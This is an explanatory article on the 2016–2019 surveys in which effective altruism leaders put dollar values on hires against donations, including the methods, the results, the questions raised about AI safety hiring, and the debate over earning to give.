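# Surveys of effective altruism leaders on the value of hires versus donations, 2017–2019

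## Why the surveys were run and what they asked

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. They have concentrated on global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals and threats to humanity's long-term future, including risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice organisation, researches jobs and advises people who want to do good through their work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement as a whole. It organised the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting of senior people from EA organisations, and its invitees made up most of the survey samples.

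Members of the movement who are choosing a career can broadly either do direct work or earn to give. Direct work means working on a problem oneself, at a charity, research institute, company or government body. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. For example, a programmer worried about AI can apply to a safety institute, or stay at a software company and donate a third of her salary to the institute. Which helps more depends on what the institute lacks. If it has good applicants but cannot pay them, it is funding-constrained, and her donations help more. If it has money but cannot find suitable people to spend it on, it is talent-constrained, and she does more by joining, provided she is suitable. 80,000 Hours ran its surveys largely to find out which constraint applied.

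### The argument for looking at talent

In its early years, the effective altruism movement tended to focus on funding. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought this was one of its more serious mistakes. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, Todd (2015) traced the focus to the founders' original question of how to spend money to do the most good. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, looks for charities that can use more donations, and people who had spent years looking for such funding gaps had unsurprisingly found them.

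Todd was responding to, among others, a forum post in favour of 50 to 80 per cent of members earning to give in the long run. That estimate was based on the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that a couple of people can run and that can absorb millions of dollars. But GiveWell had chosen the foundation precisely because it lacked money. The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion if it starts from GiveWell itself, or from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on AI risk.

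He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. For economists, he expressed this in terms of elasticities, with output responding far more to the talent than to the money needed to hire it at market rates. He did not quantify "much more". He granted that money can always buy some talent at some price, but in a talent-constrained cause this happens slowly, through unusually high pay or years of training.

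Three years later, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* defined talent constraint for single organisations. An organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, this definition oddly allows a post to count as talent-constrained merely because its best candidates would earn little elsewhere. By then 80,000 Hours preferred to drop the general term and name the specific skill that was lacking.

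AI safety was one of Todd's main examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining good proposals needed. Todd knew of other large funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought there were too few researchers. He thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills take years to acquire and few people were interested. In a footnote, he speculated that only people who share a funder's concern about the risk are worth hiring in practice, because the funder can hardly tell from day to day whether ordinary computer scientists who don't care about it are making progress. Some funders, however, held back because they doubted that the research was tractable, and they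 would be persuaded by a demonstration of progress.

He made exceptions. Cash transfers to the very poor could absorb enormous sums, so anyone who thought no other option was better should see money as the main problem. Campaigns against factory farming had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to employ them.

Todd suggested measuring this by asking the leaders in a cause how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had already tried this on a small scale, asking four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two of the four gave figures in the millions.

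Todd did not want earning to give to disappear. He thought it most promising for people who:

- want a career with little direct impact, such as architecture, and still want to do good;
- fit a very high-earning job unusually well, for instance in quantitative trading or a technology start-up;
- are so unsure which cause to support that they would rather save and decide later;
- see business as the best place to build up skills and standing;
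- will devote only part of their resources to helping others, and less than it takes to become expert in a scarce skill;
- already serve as well-known advocates of earning to give;
- are some way down the path and doing well.

Any of these counted for something, and several together made a strong case. He called the whole question difficult and still very uncertain.

### A first attempt in 2016

80,000 Hours asked sixteen EA organisations in August 2016 whether they were constrained more by talent or by funding, and reported the results in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). The organisations included GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. On a scale from 1 (predominantly talent-constrained) to 5 (funding-constrained), their average answer was 2.1. Yet their managers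 spent slightly more time on fundraising (12 per cent) than on hiring (9 per cent). 80,000 Hours acknowledged the tension and suggested that the right candidates might not exist, or that the organisations might be putting too little effort into finding them.

For the dollar question, twelve organisations stated what sum in donations would leave them "indifferent between hiring and not hiring" the last person they had hired. The mean answer was $505,000 and the median was $307,000, because a few answers were very high. 80,000 Hours concluded from the mean that someone as skilled as the people these organisations were hiring at the margin should earn to give if their donations would exceed $500,000 in total during the few years the job would have lasted. This implied that the job was better for anyone who could donate less. Using the median would have lowered the threshold to about $300,000,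 and more people would have exceeded it.

80,000 Hours added a correction on 27 March 2017, saying that the question had not specified whether the donations were a single payment or an annual one. It now gave ranges of $126,000 to $505,000 for the mean and $77,000 to $307,000 for the median. The lower figures are the original ones divided by four, the average number of years that people in their late twenties stay in a job. That division makes sense only if the ranges are yearly amounts. So a person using the rule to compare the two careers might have to donate $126,000 a year to match the job, or four times as much, and nobody could tell which the respondents had meant.

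### The dollar question of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours rewrote the question for its next survey, reported in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). It asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire, separately for junior and senior staff, and name the financial compensation they would have needed "today" to be indifferent about that person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. 80,000 Hours kept most of this question the following year, in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), but asked leaders to imagine "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

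The answer is the sum at which a leader would be indifferent between keeping the employee and taking the money. This is the hire's retention value, although strictly only the 2018 wording describes retention. The 2017 question was about a hire starting three years late, while the 2018 question was about losing a current employee. 80,000 Hours still presented the two years' answers side by side, and its 2018 list of key findings described the new answers in the 2017 terms, as the price of having the right person three years earlier.

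The 2018 survey asked leaders about a typical recent hire. The junior posts they had in mind were jobs such as research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer. The senior ones were director of operations, director of research, and chief executive or founder, so a "senior hire" could be the person the whole organisation depended on. Readers of a careers site want to know about future hires, but the question's author, Rob Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, explained in the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) why he asked about past ones. He said leaders could hardly forecast the value of a future hire without knowing how well the search would go. And if he had asked what they had expected of an employee before hiring, they would probably have reported what they thought of the employee now.

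The surveys specified *compensation received today*, meaning a single, immediate payment, which fixed the fault in the 2016 survey. The timing matters because organisations preferred earlier donations, discounting later ones at a median rate of 14 per cent a year in the 2017 survey. If a leader named $300,000, a donor could match that with $100,000 a year for three years, ignoring delay. At a 14 per cent discount rate, with each gift arriving at the end of the year, it would take about $129,000 a year. The compensation also had to be new money. 80,000 Hours noted that leaders would have answered differently if asked what they would pay out of their existing budgets.

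The fixed period of three years lets a reader compare the answer with a salary or a plan for giving. An organisation that loses an employee also stops paying them, so any answer above zero ought to mean that the work is worth more than it costs. A later note, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), sets out the full calculation. It starts with the extra impact the organisation has over the three years because of the employee, then subtracts the salary, the value of what managers could have done with the time the employee takes up, and any other downside of hiring, such as a change in the organisation's culture. If somebody else would have filled the post, it also subtracts what that person would have contributed. Few respondents can have worked through all this, as 80,000 Hours' impression was that most spent a couple of minutes on the answer.

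### Why "or anyone" matters

Without the words "or anyone", the question would have measured something much narrower. If a researcher left MIRI for the Future of Humanity Institute and carried on with much the same work, MIRI would have a vacancy but the world would have lost little. A director who cared about AI risk more than about MIRI might then ask for almost nothing in compensation. With "or anyone" included, the research stops altogether. 80,000 Hours summarised the 2017 question this way, as the price of having the last hire "disappear and not do valuable work" for three years.

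The phrase also brings the question closer to the choice Todd had written about. Someone who gives up direct work to earn to give becomes unavailable to every EA employer and donates money instead. If the hypothetical employee could have moved to another EA organisation, the answers would have had little bearing on that choice.

The wording still allows the employer to fill the post with somebody else, so a leader with an almost equally good second candidate should name a low figure. This is the issue of replaceability, which concerns who would otherwise have done the job and what that person would do instead. If the replacement comes from another EA organisation, that organisation then has a gap to fill, and 80,000 Hours thought respondents probably left this loss out of their answers. The comparison was also uneven, because the employee would be unavailable to every organisation while the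 money would go only to the one answering.

### What changed in 2019

The surveys were never only about the dollar figure, and the other questions lasted longer.

| Subject | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in short supply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talent and funding constraints | One scale, 1–5 | Two scales, 0–4 | Two scales, 0–4 | Two scales, 1–5 |
| Dollar value of a hire | Last hire, no period stated | Recent hire, arriving three years later | Recent hire, stopping work for three years | No figure published |
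| Value of a donation now against one later | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One hire now against two later | No | No | Yes | No |
| What Open Philanthropy should pay to add, for example, an AI safety researcher | No | No | Yes | No |

Using two scales instead of one was an improvement. On the 2016 scale, an organisation could be rated short of people only if it was also rated well funded, but many organisations are short of both people and money, or of neither. An organisation may have funds and applicants but still lack management capacity, which is the time and ability of its existing staff to select, train and supervise new hires.

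In its 2018 report, 80,000 Hours wrote that some questions had been less informative than it had hoped. For the next survey, it expected either to ask entirely new questions or to interview fewer people in depth, talking through their answers until they reached a settled view. In May 2019 it published a rough, untested draft of a new dollar question. In the draft, an organisation is about to hire, and a genie offers one of two things. The first is an extra applicant, conjured from thin air, who is as much better than the next best candidate as the organisation's last hire seemed when it was deciding whether to hire them. The second is a sum of money distributed among whichever organisations or people the respondent nominates, so that it can go wherever it would do the most good.

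That summer CEA and 80,000 Hours sent a joint survey to the invitees of the EA Leaders Forum. They repeated the 2018 question about which skills organisations and the movement would need over the next five years, and asked again how much shortages of talent and funding held each organisation back. The published results give no dollar value for a hire, under either the old wording or the genie wording. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with CEA and 80,000 Hours to survey people attending the Meta Coordination Forum, a similar gathering, and that survey again covered the value of hires.

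## What the leaders answered, and what is known about AI safety organisations

### Who answered

Thirty-eight people answered the survey in 2017, 37 in 2018 and 33 in 2019. The response rate fell from 86 per cent to about two-thirds and then to 59 per cent (33 of 56). Respondents could skip questions, and in 2017 and 2018 only 23 to 27 of them put a dollar value on a hire.

Seven or eight respondents a year worked for employers concerned largely or partly with AI risk. In 2017 three came from the Future of Humanity Institute, two from MIRI, and one each from AI Impacts (a small research group housed at MIRI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the AI company DeepMind. 80,000 Hours called DeepMind a slightly odd inclusion and explained that the respondent had recently left one of the other organisations. OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley were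 added in 2018, with one respondent each. Every year the largest group came from Open Philanthropy, and three respondents worked for 80,000 Hours itself.

Jacy Reese, who worked at the Sentience Institute and had taken the 2017 survey, objected to the mix of organisations surveyed in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the results. He counted 14 respondents from organisations that build the movement or compare causes, 12.5 from organisations focused on the far future, 3 from poverty organisations and 1.5 from animal organisations. The halves come from his own employer, which he split between two causes. He was not surprised that such a group favoured movement-building and the far future, and he did not want 80,000 Hours to present the results as a general survey of EA leaders. Rob Wiblin replied that he had looked for organisations with full-time staff that had helped found the movement,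 or whose founders or current leaders identified mainly with it. Wiblin added that he had listed the organisations near the top of the article so readers could see whose views these were, but Reese answered that most people don't read that carefully.

In 2018, the median respondent thought a dollar given to the movement's Long-Term Future Fund did about 1.7 times as much good as one given to its fund for building the EA community. The median respondent also thought the community-building fund was ten times as cost-effective as the animal welfare fund and twenty times as cost-effective as the global development fund. In a different survey in 2017, 41 per cent of the 1,450 ordinary members who responded named poverty reduction as their top priority.

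80,000 Hours tested whether its choice of respondents explained this. Giving each organisation a single vote changed little. It then wrote to 20 committed members of the movement who worked at GiveWell or at poverty and animal charities, and 13 replied. At the median, they valued the animal fund a third more than the long-term and community funds, and the global development fund a third as much as those two. This ranking differed from the leaders', but almost half of these staff preferred the community or long-term fund to the funds for animals and poverty, so the leaders' view had some support outside the group first surveyed.

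Commenters raised the same complaint about the 2019 results, in which respondents on average wanted 54 per cent of the movement's resources to go to the long-term future and 24 per cent to near-term causes. CEA staff replied that they had invited people who shape the movement's overall direction, and agreed that the event leaned towards the long term. CEA's executive director conceded that the attendees were some people its staff had thought it useful to bring together for a few days, not a definitive list of EA leaders.

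### The dollar figures

The table gives the retention values for a typical recent hire.

| | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 90th percentile | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,210,000 |

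The 2017 columns use the figures from the 2018 report. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours had reported slightly lower means of $7.6 million for senior hires and $1.2 million for junior hires.

As in 2016, a few very high answers pull the means far above the medians, since an answer can run to tens of millions but can hardly go below zero. For junior hires in 2017, the mean was higher than even the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten leaders gave a figure below the mean.

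One 2017 answer raised the mean for a senior hire from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. If 24 people answered, that leader must have asked for roughly $100 million. 80,000 Hours said the answer was not an error and published the mean with and without it. It also published a mean that weighted each organisation by its share of the combined budget and split that weight among its respondents. The same answer raised this weighted mean from $4.1 million to $12.8 million, so it must have carried about 9 per cent of the weight, compared with 4 per cent in the simple mean.

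The high figures came from several leaders, however. In 2018, nine of the 27 named $10 million or more for a senior hire, and seven named at least $1 million for a junior one.

The medians are safer to use than the means, but they are also unstable. The senior median tripled in a year in which the mean fell, yet 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar. That description is probably right, because with about two dozen answers and a fiftyfold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the median can move a lot when a few people change their minds or different people respond.

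The dollar figures change even more with a different kind of organisation. Six staff from poverty and animal charities also answered the dollar question in 2018, and 80,000 Hours printed the results in an appendix. Their median was $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one. Both figures are less than a tenth of the corresponding medians in the main sample and below its 10th percentile. Six people are very few, but the gap is large, and it makes Reese's complaint about the sample stronger for the dollar figures than for the ranking of causes he had in mind.

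Respondents also made mistakes through haste. In 2017, many answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x when 80,000 Hours wanted x. In 2018, some considered only the benefit to their own organisation when the question concerned the world as a whole. 80,000 Hours also warned that the 2017 figures, which had circulated widely by then, might have primed the 2018 answers. The second survey therefore confirms the first less strongly than the similar results suggest.

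### Other ways of asking

80,000 Hours also asked directly what held organisations back. On scales from 0 to 4, respondents in 2018 rated themselves 2.8 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint, compared with 2.6 and 1.1 the year before. The ratings barely changed in 2019. Many organisations rated neither constraint as heavy. When the 2019 respondents were invited to write in other constraints, they most often named management capacity and the ability to absorb new staff. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Another's organisation had frozen hiring because it had no permanent chief executive.

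The poverty and animal staff gave almost the same ratings as the leaders. Nine of them averaged 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 2.6 and 1.6 on the leaders' scale. Although the two groups reported similar shortages, the dollar values they put on their staff differed by a factor of ten. Those values must partly reflect something else, perhaps the size of the organisations' budgets or how much good the respondents thought an extra dollar would do.

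80,000 Hours also asked leaders in 2017 how much more good an organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice the pool of applicants after adjusting for quality. The 18 answers averaged 28 per cent for funding and 49 per cent for applicants when weighted by size, and 36 and 48 per cent unweighted. Leaders again favoured people over money, but by much less than a figure of $1 million per senior hire might suggest. 80,000 Hours admitted that respondents may have had quite different ideas of what a doubled pool meant.

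It also asked the organisations that felt most short of people what they would do with more money for recruitment. One respondent estimated that a 50 per cent pay rise would increase hiring by only about 10 per cent but raise total costs by about 30 per cent, because existing staff would expect the rise too. Others mentioned university pay rules or resentment among colleagues, and one said of qualified candidates that "they just don't really exist". A few disagreed and would have raised salaries, hired a recruiter or paid for more trials.

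In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders about the urgency of hiring. Leaders were asked to think of their last good hire and say after how many years two equally able people would be worth as much as that one person had been on arrival. The median answer was two years. If each year of delay divides the value of a hire by 1 + r, this answer implies that (1 + r)² = 2, so r is about 41 per cent a year. Three of the 24 respondents answered six months, which implies that (1 + r)^0.5 = 2 and r is 300 per cent.

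The median discount rate for donations that year was 16 per cent, which means a leader would wait more than four and a half years to receive twice the donation. For hires, a leader would wait only two years to get two people instead of one. This fits the view that people were the scarcer resource. However, some respondents told 80,000 Hours that they had given the second person little value because they had no use for two people with the same skills, which raises the discount rate for hires for a reason unrelated to urgency. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to make big career changes based on the result.

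### Which skills were scarce

The table shows how many leaders picked each of the main skills, for their own organisation and for the movement as a whole.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2017 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist research | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 7 | 23 | 23 |
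| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |

Operations, the work of running an organisation's hiring, offices and finances, ranked first in 2018 when the two columns for that year are added together. In 2017 the top option had been good judgement and wide knowledge, with 41 mentions. The 2018 list replaced this with narrower options, such as forecasting ability and a talent for setting priorities, which partly explains why the top skill changed. But mentions of operations did rise, from 23 to 41. In 2019 operations fell further than any other skill and ranked sixth. CEA suggested that the movement might have begun to fill the gap. It also noticed that more leaders saw a need for operations staff in their own organisation than in the movement at large, so leaders may have underestimated the need elsewhere. Management, research and policy stayed in demand.

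Policy was the skill leaders most often wanted for the movement, but few wanted policy experts for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether leaders hoped these experts would enter government, join outside policy organisations or found new ones. The pattern was similar but weaker for machine learning. Philosophers got two mentions in each year, which 80,000 Hours attributed to an oversupply of them in the movement.

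### What is known about AI safety

80,000 Hours anonymised the answers at the respondents' request and did not break the retention values down by cause, so there is no dollar figure for AI safety organisations as a group. Readers also cannot tell whether the respondents from MIRI and DeepMind gave high or low answers.

The closest substitute is a 2018 question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one more person to the movement who could get a particular kind of job. Eighteen people answered, the fewest for any question that year. They came from the whole sample, so the figures are at least partly outsiders' valuations.

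| Person able to get a job in | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,290,000 | $8,200,000 |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1,430,000 | $3,950,000 | $10,000,000 |
| A senior US government security post related to AI | $450,000 | $2,500,000 | $11,830,000 | $21,500,000 |

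The median answer for a researcher on catastrophic biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was $950,000. The government post has the same median as technical research, but its mean is more than three times as high, so a few people must have given very large figures for it. With 18 answers, a single reply of $100 million would add over $5 million to the mean.

The technical researcher's $2.5 million is more than five times the median retention value of a junior hire, but the retention question covered three years, whereas here the newcomer stays permanently. That difference may matter less than it seems. If leaders really discounted hires at 41 per cent a year, the first three years would account for about 65 per cent of the value of an endless career, so permanence would raise the figure by only about half.

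A more serious difficulty is that respondents may have made different assumptions about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, some may have assumed that the payment would displace that year's grants for the long-term future. Others may have assumed that it would displace the last money the foundation would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. Based on the median ratings of the four funds, a dollar for the long-term future did over thirty times as much good as one for global development. Two respondents who agreed on the value of a safety researcher could therefore have given answers that differed by a factor of thirty.

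MIRI's public statements about its hiring provide a useful check on these claims. In a 2015 interview, MIRI staff member Malo Bourgon estimated that it would take a yearly donation of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to outweigh a marginal research hire, depending on the person. MIRI had just doubled its research team and was not actively looking to hire for the next six months, so it could value another researcher highly without having a vacancy. In December 2016, it still called itself "fairly funding-constrained".

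A year later, MIRI raised $2.5 million in its fundraiser, twice its highest target, and said it could expand the research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires" (MIRI 2017). It wanted around ten new research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. Software development had been one of the least requested skills in the 2017 survey, with four mentions, so this general survey of EA organisations was a poor guide to MIRI's needs.

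By November 2018 MIRI's research staff had grown by two, out of a planned ten (MIRI 2018). It had spent about $3.5 million that year, compared with a forecast of $2.8 million. Some of the extra money went on higher pay and on eight all-expenses-paid workshops that introduced computer scientists to AI risk. The workshops had produced one full-time researcher and around ten promising candidates. Someone who recruited for MIRI had earlier questioned the distinction between talent and funding constraints, asking which one an institute has if it cannot find a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year. The recruiter agreed that mathematicians were harder to find than donors, but thought that reliable funding would make them much easier to find. MIRI was asking for donations in 2017 and 2018 and had every reason to stress what more money could do, but the workshops are concrete evidence that money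 could bring in recruits, though slowly.

Money did not remove the other obstacles to hiring. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with MIRI's recruiting, had predicted in November 2018 that it would hire about ten engineers over the next year, and it hired about five. Speaking for himself, he explained that he had become pickier because small differences in competence greatly affected output in MIRI's kind of work. Engineers there also had to decide what to work on. He thought MIRI could probably have hired good engineers it was turning away if it had had more management capacity. At the end of 2019 it had eight more research staff than two years earlier, and a ninth was due to start in February.

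## The case that the answers favoured direct work over earning to give

### From a dollar figure to a career

80,000 Hours used the retention values to argue that people who could get these jobs should usually take them instead of earning to give. If a leader would need $1 million in extra donations today to accept losing a senior employee for three years, the employee's work is worth $1 million in donations to that organisation. If the organisation is also among the best places to donate, $1 million given there does about as much good as $1 million given to any other top charity. The employee would then have to donate more than $1 million over the three years to do more good by earning to give, which few people can do. In 2017, 80,000 Hours concluded that many of these workers were having much more impact than they could by earning to give.

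The strength of this argument depends on how senior the post is. Spread evenly over three years, the median for a senior hire is about $330,000 a year in the 2017 survey and $1 million a year in the 2018 one. For a junior hire, it is about $83,000 and $150,000. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of its current career guide, describes Jeff, a Google software engineer who earned roughly $250,000 in 2012 and donated half of it. His donation of about $125,000 is far below both senior figures but falls between the two junior ones. On these medians, a well-paid engineer should prefer a senior post to earning to give, but could reasonably choose either over the other if the post is junior.

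The argument also assumes that the organisation is one of the best places to donate. Someone earning to give can donate anywhere, and if another charity does twice as much good per dollar, giving it $500,000 does as much good as giving the organisation the $1 million. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this in 2018, adding that donating to an organisation that needed money more could be better still.

It also listed signs that a person was in a position to do such valuable work:

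- They fit the role extremely well, and clearly better than the next candidate.
- They have an offer from one of the organisations most short of people, which tended to be the larger ones.
- The role is fairly senior.
- They need little training. The survey asked about staff whom the organisation had already selected and trained, so the answers overstate the value of a newcomer who can't "hit the ground running".
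- They could not earn very large amounts elsewhere. 80,000 Hours added this condition in 2018.

In 2018 it also wrote that these jobs were "not for most people". Few people have the attitude, skills and experience the organisations want, which is why leaders value those who do so highly. A high retention value is therefore not evidence that a typical reader could get the job.

### Why not raise pay?

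If an employer would rather keep someone than receive $1 million, it should be willing to offer candidates much more than an ordinary charity salary. Yet these organisations had vacancies at ordinary pay. Either the leaders overstated what their staff were worth, or higher pay would not have brought in many more people.

Of the leaders who answered this question in 2017, some would have raised pay, while several worried mainly about the cost or about fairness to existing staff. One of the latter group guessed that a 50 per cent pay rise would lead to about 10 per cent more hires and raise total costs by about 30 per cent. On that guess, an organisation that spends $1 million and hires three people a year would pay $300,000 more for 0.3 extra hires, or $1 million per extra hire. That is four times the 2017 median value of a junior hire and equal to the median for a senior one. The respondent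 also expected existing staff to stay longer and become perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more productive, which would recover some of the cost.

Another leader thought higher pay would do little to attract the best candidates, because they were also the most altruistic, and would make the organisation look worse to donors. A third said the difficulty was coming to trust people and training them, not a shortage of people who could eventually do the work. But one organisation told 80,000 Hours that it had looked for marketing staff and "came up dry" because it could not afford the quality it needed.

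80,000 Hours later gave an example in its article on misconceptions about talent gaps. An organisation with ten equally paid staff raises the salary it offers by 10 per cent to attract one more person. It gives everyone the same rise out of fairness, so its pay bill goes from 10 salaries to 11 × 1.1 = 12.1, and the new hire costs about twice the old salary. The cost of the hire grows with the number of existing staff, and with fifty it would be about six times the old salary.

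Pay rises are expensive for this reason, but they could still be worth the money. If the ten staff earn $70,000 each, the newcomer costs $77,000 a year more than an ordinary salary, or $231,000 over three years. Retention values are already net of salary, so they can be compared directly with this sum. Even the 2017 junior median of $250,000 is slightly higher, and the senior medians are several times higher. An organisation that believed its own answers should therefore have raised pay, provided that 10 per cent was enough to attract somebody.

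The reply to the objection depends on how weakly candidates respond to pay. The evidence that they respond weakly is a handful of guesses and cases such as MIRI, which was flexible about pay and still fell far short of its hiring target. 80,000 Hours called the issue particularly complicated. It thought an organisation short of people for a role should seriously consider paying more, but doubted that this would fully solve the problem.

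### How the results entered the advice

80,000 Hours began steering people away from earning to give with Todd's 2015 article on talent gaps, a year before it first surveyed EA organisations. Its reasons were that large funders, above all Open Philanthropy, had begun entering its priority areas in 2014, and that the supply of suitable people had not kept up. The surveys provided numerical support for this advice and made 80,000 Hours more confident in it.

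In the 2017 report, 80,000 Hours told readers unsure of their fit that there was "huge value" in finding out, and that a job of this kind was probably their best option if they did fit. In August 2018 it published *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, which sorted its recommendations into five categories, the fifth being "Otherwise, earn to give". The article also listed ten especially competitive "priority paths". Nine were forms of direct work, including technical AI safety research, AI policy, and work at EA organisations, and the tenth was earning to give in quantitative trading.

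80,000 Hours also measured its own success partly in donation equivalents. It rates the career changes it helps cause at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, by how much extra impact it expects from them. For its *Annual Review* (2018), it asked donors and researchers how much it was worth to bring someone into a typical 100-rated role several years sooner. They usually named $1 million to $3 million in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. 80,000 Hours had spent about $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time on each such change, so by these answers, each was worth 22 to 67 times its cost in cash.

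The return was much smaller when measured in labour. 80,000 Hours estimated that the median change of this kind added a year or more of work about as effective as its own staff's, a little over twice the staff time it took. The cash comparison looks much better because it leaves out staff time, which was worth far more than the cash spent if good staff are worth anything like what the leaders said. 80,000 Hours warned that it knew of many criticisms of valuing career changes in dollars, including significant reasons the method might overstate its impact.

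Some of the people behind these ratings had given up earning to give, or plans to do it. Michael Page was earning to give as a lawyer and left because of an 80,000 Hours article on talent gaps. He became a manager at CEA, then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later joined a think tank working on AI policy. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into direct work two years sooner. Another person had planned to earn to give in corporate law but went into AI policy research after talking to an adviser in 2017.

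### The standing of earning to give

Peter Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities, thought the movement had overcorrected away from earning to give. Commenting on the 2018 results, he agreed that anyone who could be a star at the Future of Humanity Institute should work there instead of donating $50,000 a year. But he would not have been surprised if earning to give were the best option for more than half of the people committed enough to fill in the movement's annual survey. He said it had gone from high-status to "depressing and low-status", and he wanted it to be a top career path again, not just for people who could donate $1 million a year. He later added that the August 2018 article did recommend earning to give roughly as he wanted, but that 80,000 Hours didn't communicate this clearly elsewhere.

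80,000 Hours replied that earning to give could be a great option and that it did not mean to demoralise anyone who chose it. It still recommended that most people who might eventually suit a priority path try that path first, with a back-up plan, because the potential impact was higher. It also said that earning to give was much more attractive for people focused on global health or factory farming.

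Hurford and 80,000 Hours could both be right, because Hurford was talking about all committed members and 80,000 Hours about those with some prospect of entering a priority path, who may well be a minority. They differed more over how many people should test their prospects before settling for donations. An application takes little time, but 80,000 Hours also suggested graduate school and junior policy jobs as ways in. Someone who spends years on those earns and donates less in the meantime, with no guarantee of a post at the end.

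### A warning about money

80,000 Hours also warned in its 2017 report that EA organisations could run short of funds. In the summer of 2016 it had surveyed 22 people who were earning to give and had supported CEA or 80,000 Hours. When it updated the results a year later, it estimated that they were giving a total of $11.1 million a year and would be giving $38.7 million a year in five years' time, which is growth of 28 per cent a year. It guessed that only about half would go to organisations that build the movement or advise other donors. Many of those organisations had been growing their budgets by over 50 per cent a year. At those rates, their budgets would grow more than 7.6-fold in five years, while these donations would grow only 3.5-fold.

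Open Philanthropy could have given much more, but it generally would not provide more than half of an organisation's budget, so other donors had to match its grants. 80,000 Hours thought the organisations could find the extra donors with some effort. Its forecast was rough, and three of the 22 respondents each noticeably affected the estimate. But two of the 22 had already left for direct work by the time of the update, and 80,000 Hours had cut their expected donations to zero. Each move to direct work that its advice encouraged made it slightly harder to match Open Philanthropy's grants.

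People at the 2017 Leaders Forum also thought more money would still be useful. Twenty of them guessed how much good a well-informed donor would do with a $1 billion lottery win compared with a $100 million one, and the median answer was 4.5 times as much. On that estimate, each dollar after the first $100 million would do, on average, about 39 per cent as much good as the earlier ones.

### The advice since 2020

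In a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours (2020), Todd said that the movement had first lacked money, then talented people in general, and by 2020 mostly lacked specialist skills and the organisational capacity to train people.

A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd thought the balance had shifted further towards money, leaving a larger surplus of money over people than in 2015. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes. That sum had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, and donors were giving away only around $420 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of it. For some years no new donor had appeared on the scale of Open Philanthropy's main backers, which had given the number of people time to catch up. Then high investment returns and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX increased the funds again. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried,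 was earning to give and planned to donate billions.

Part of that surplus did not exist, because FTX had misappropriated billions of dollars in customer deposits before it collapsed. Todd later wrote that funding had failed to keep pace with the growth of AI safety since ChatGPT, and that donors could have an unusually large impact by supporting work the field's largest funder had stopped funding. The case for direct work had rested partly on plentiful money, and a few very large donors could change how much was available within a year or two.

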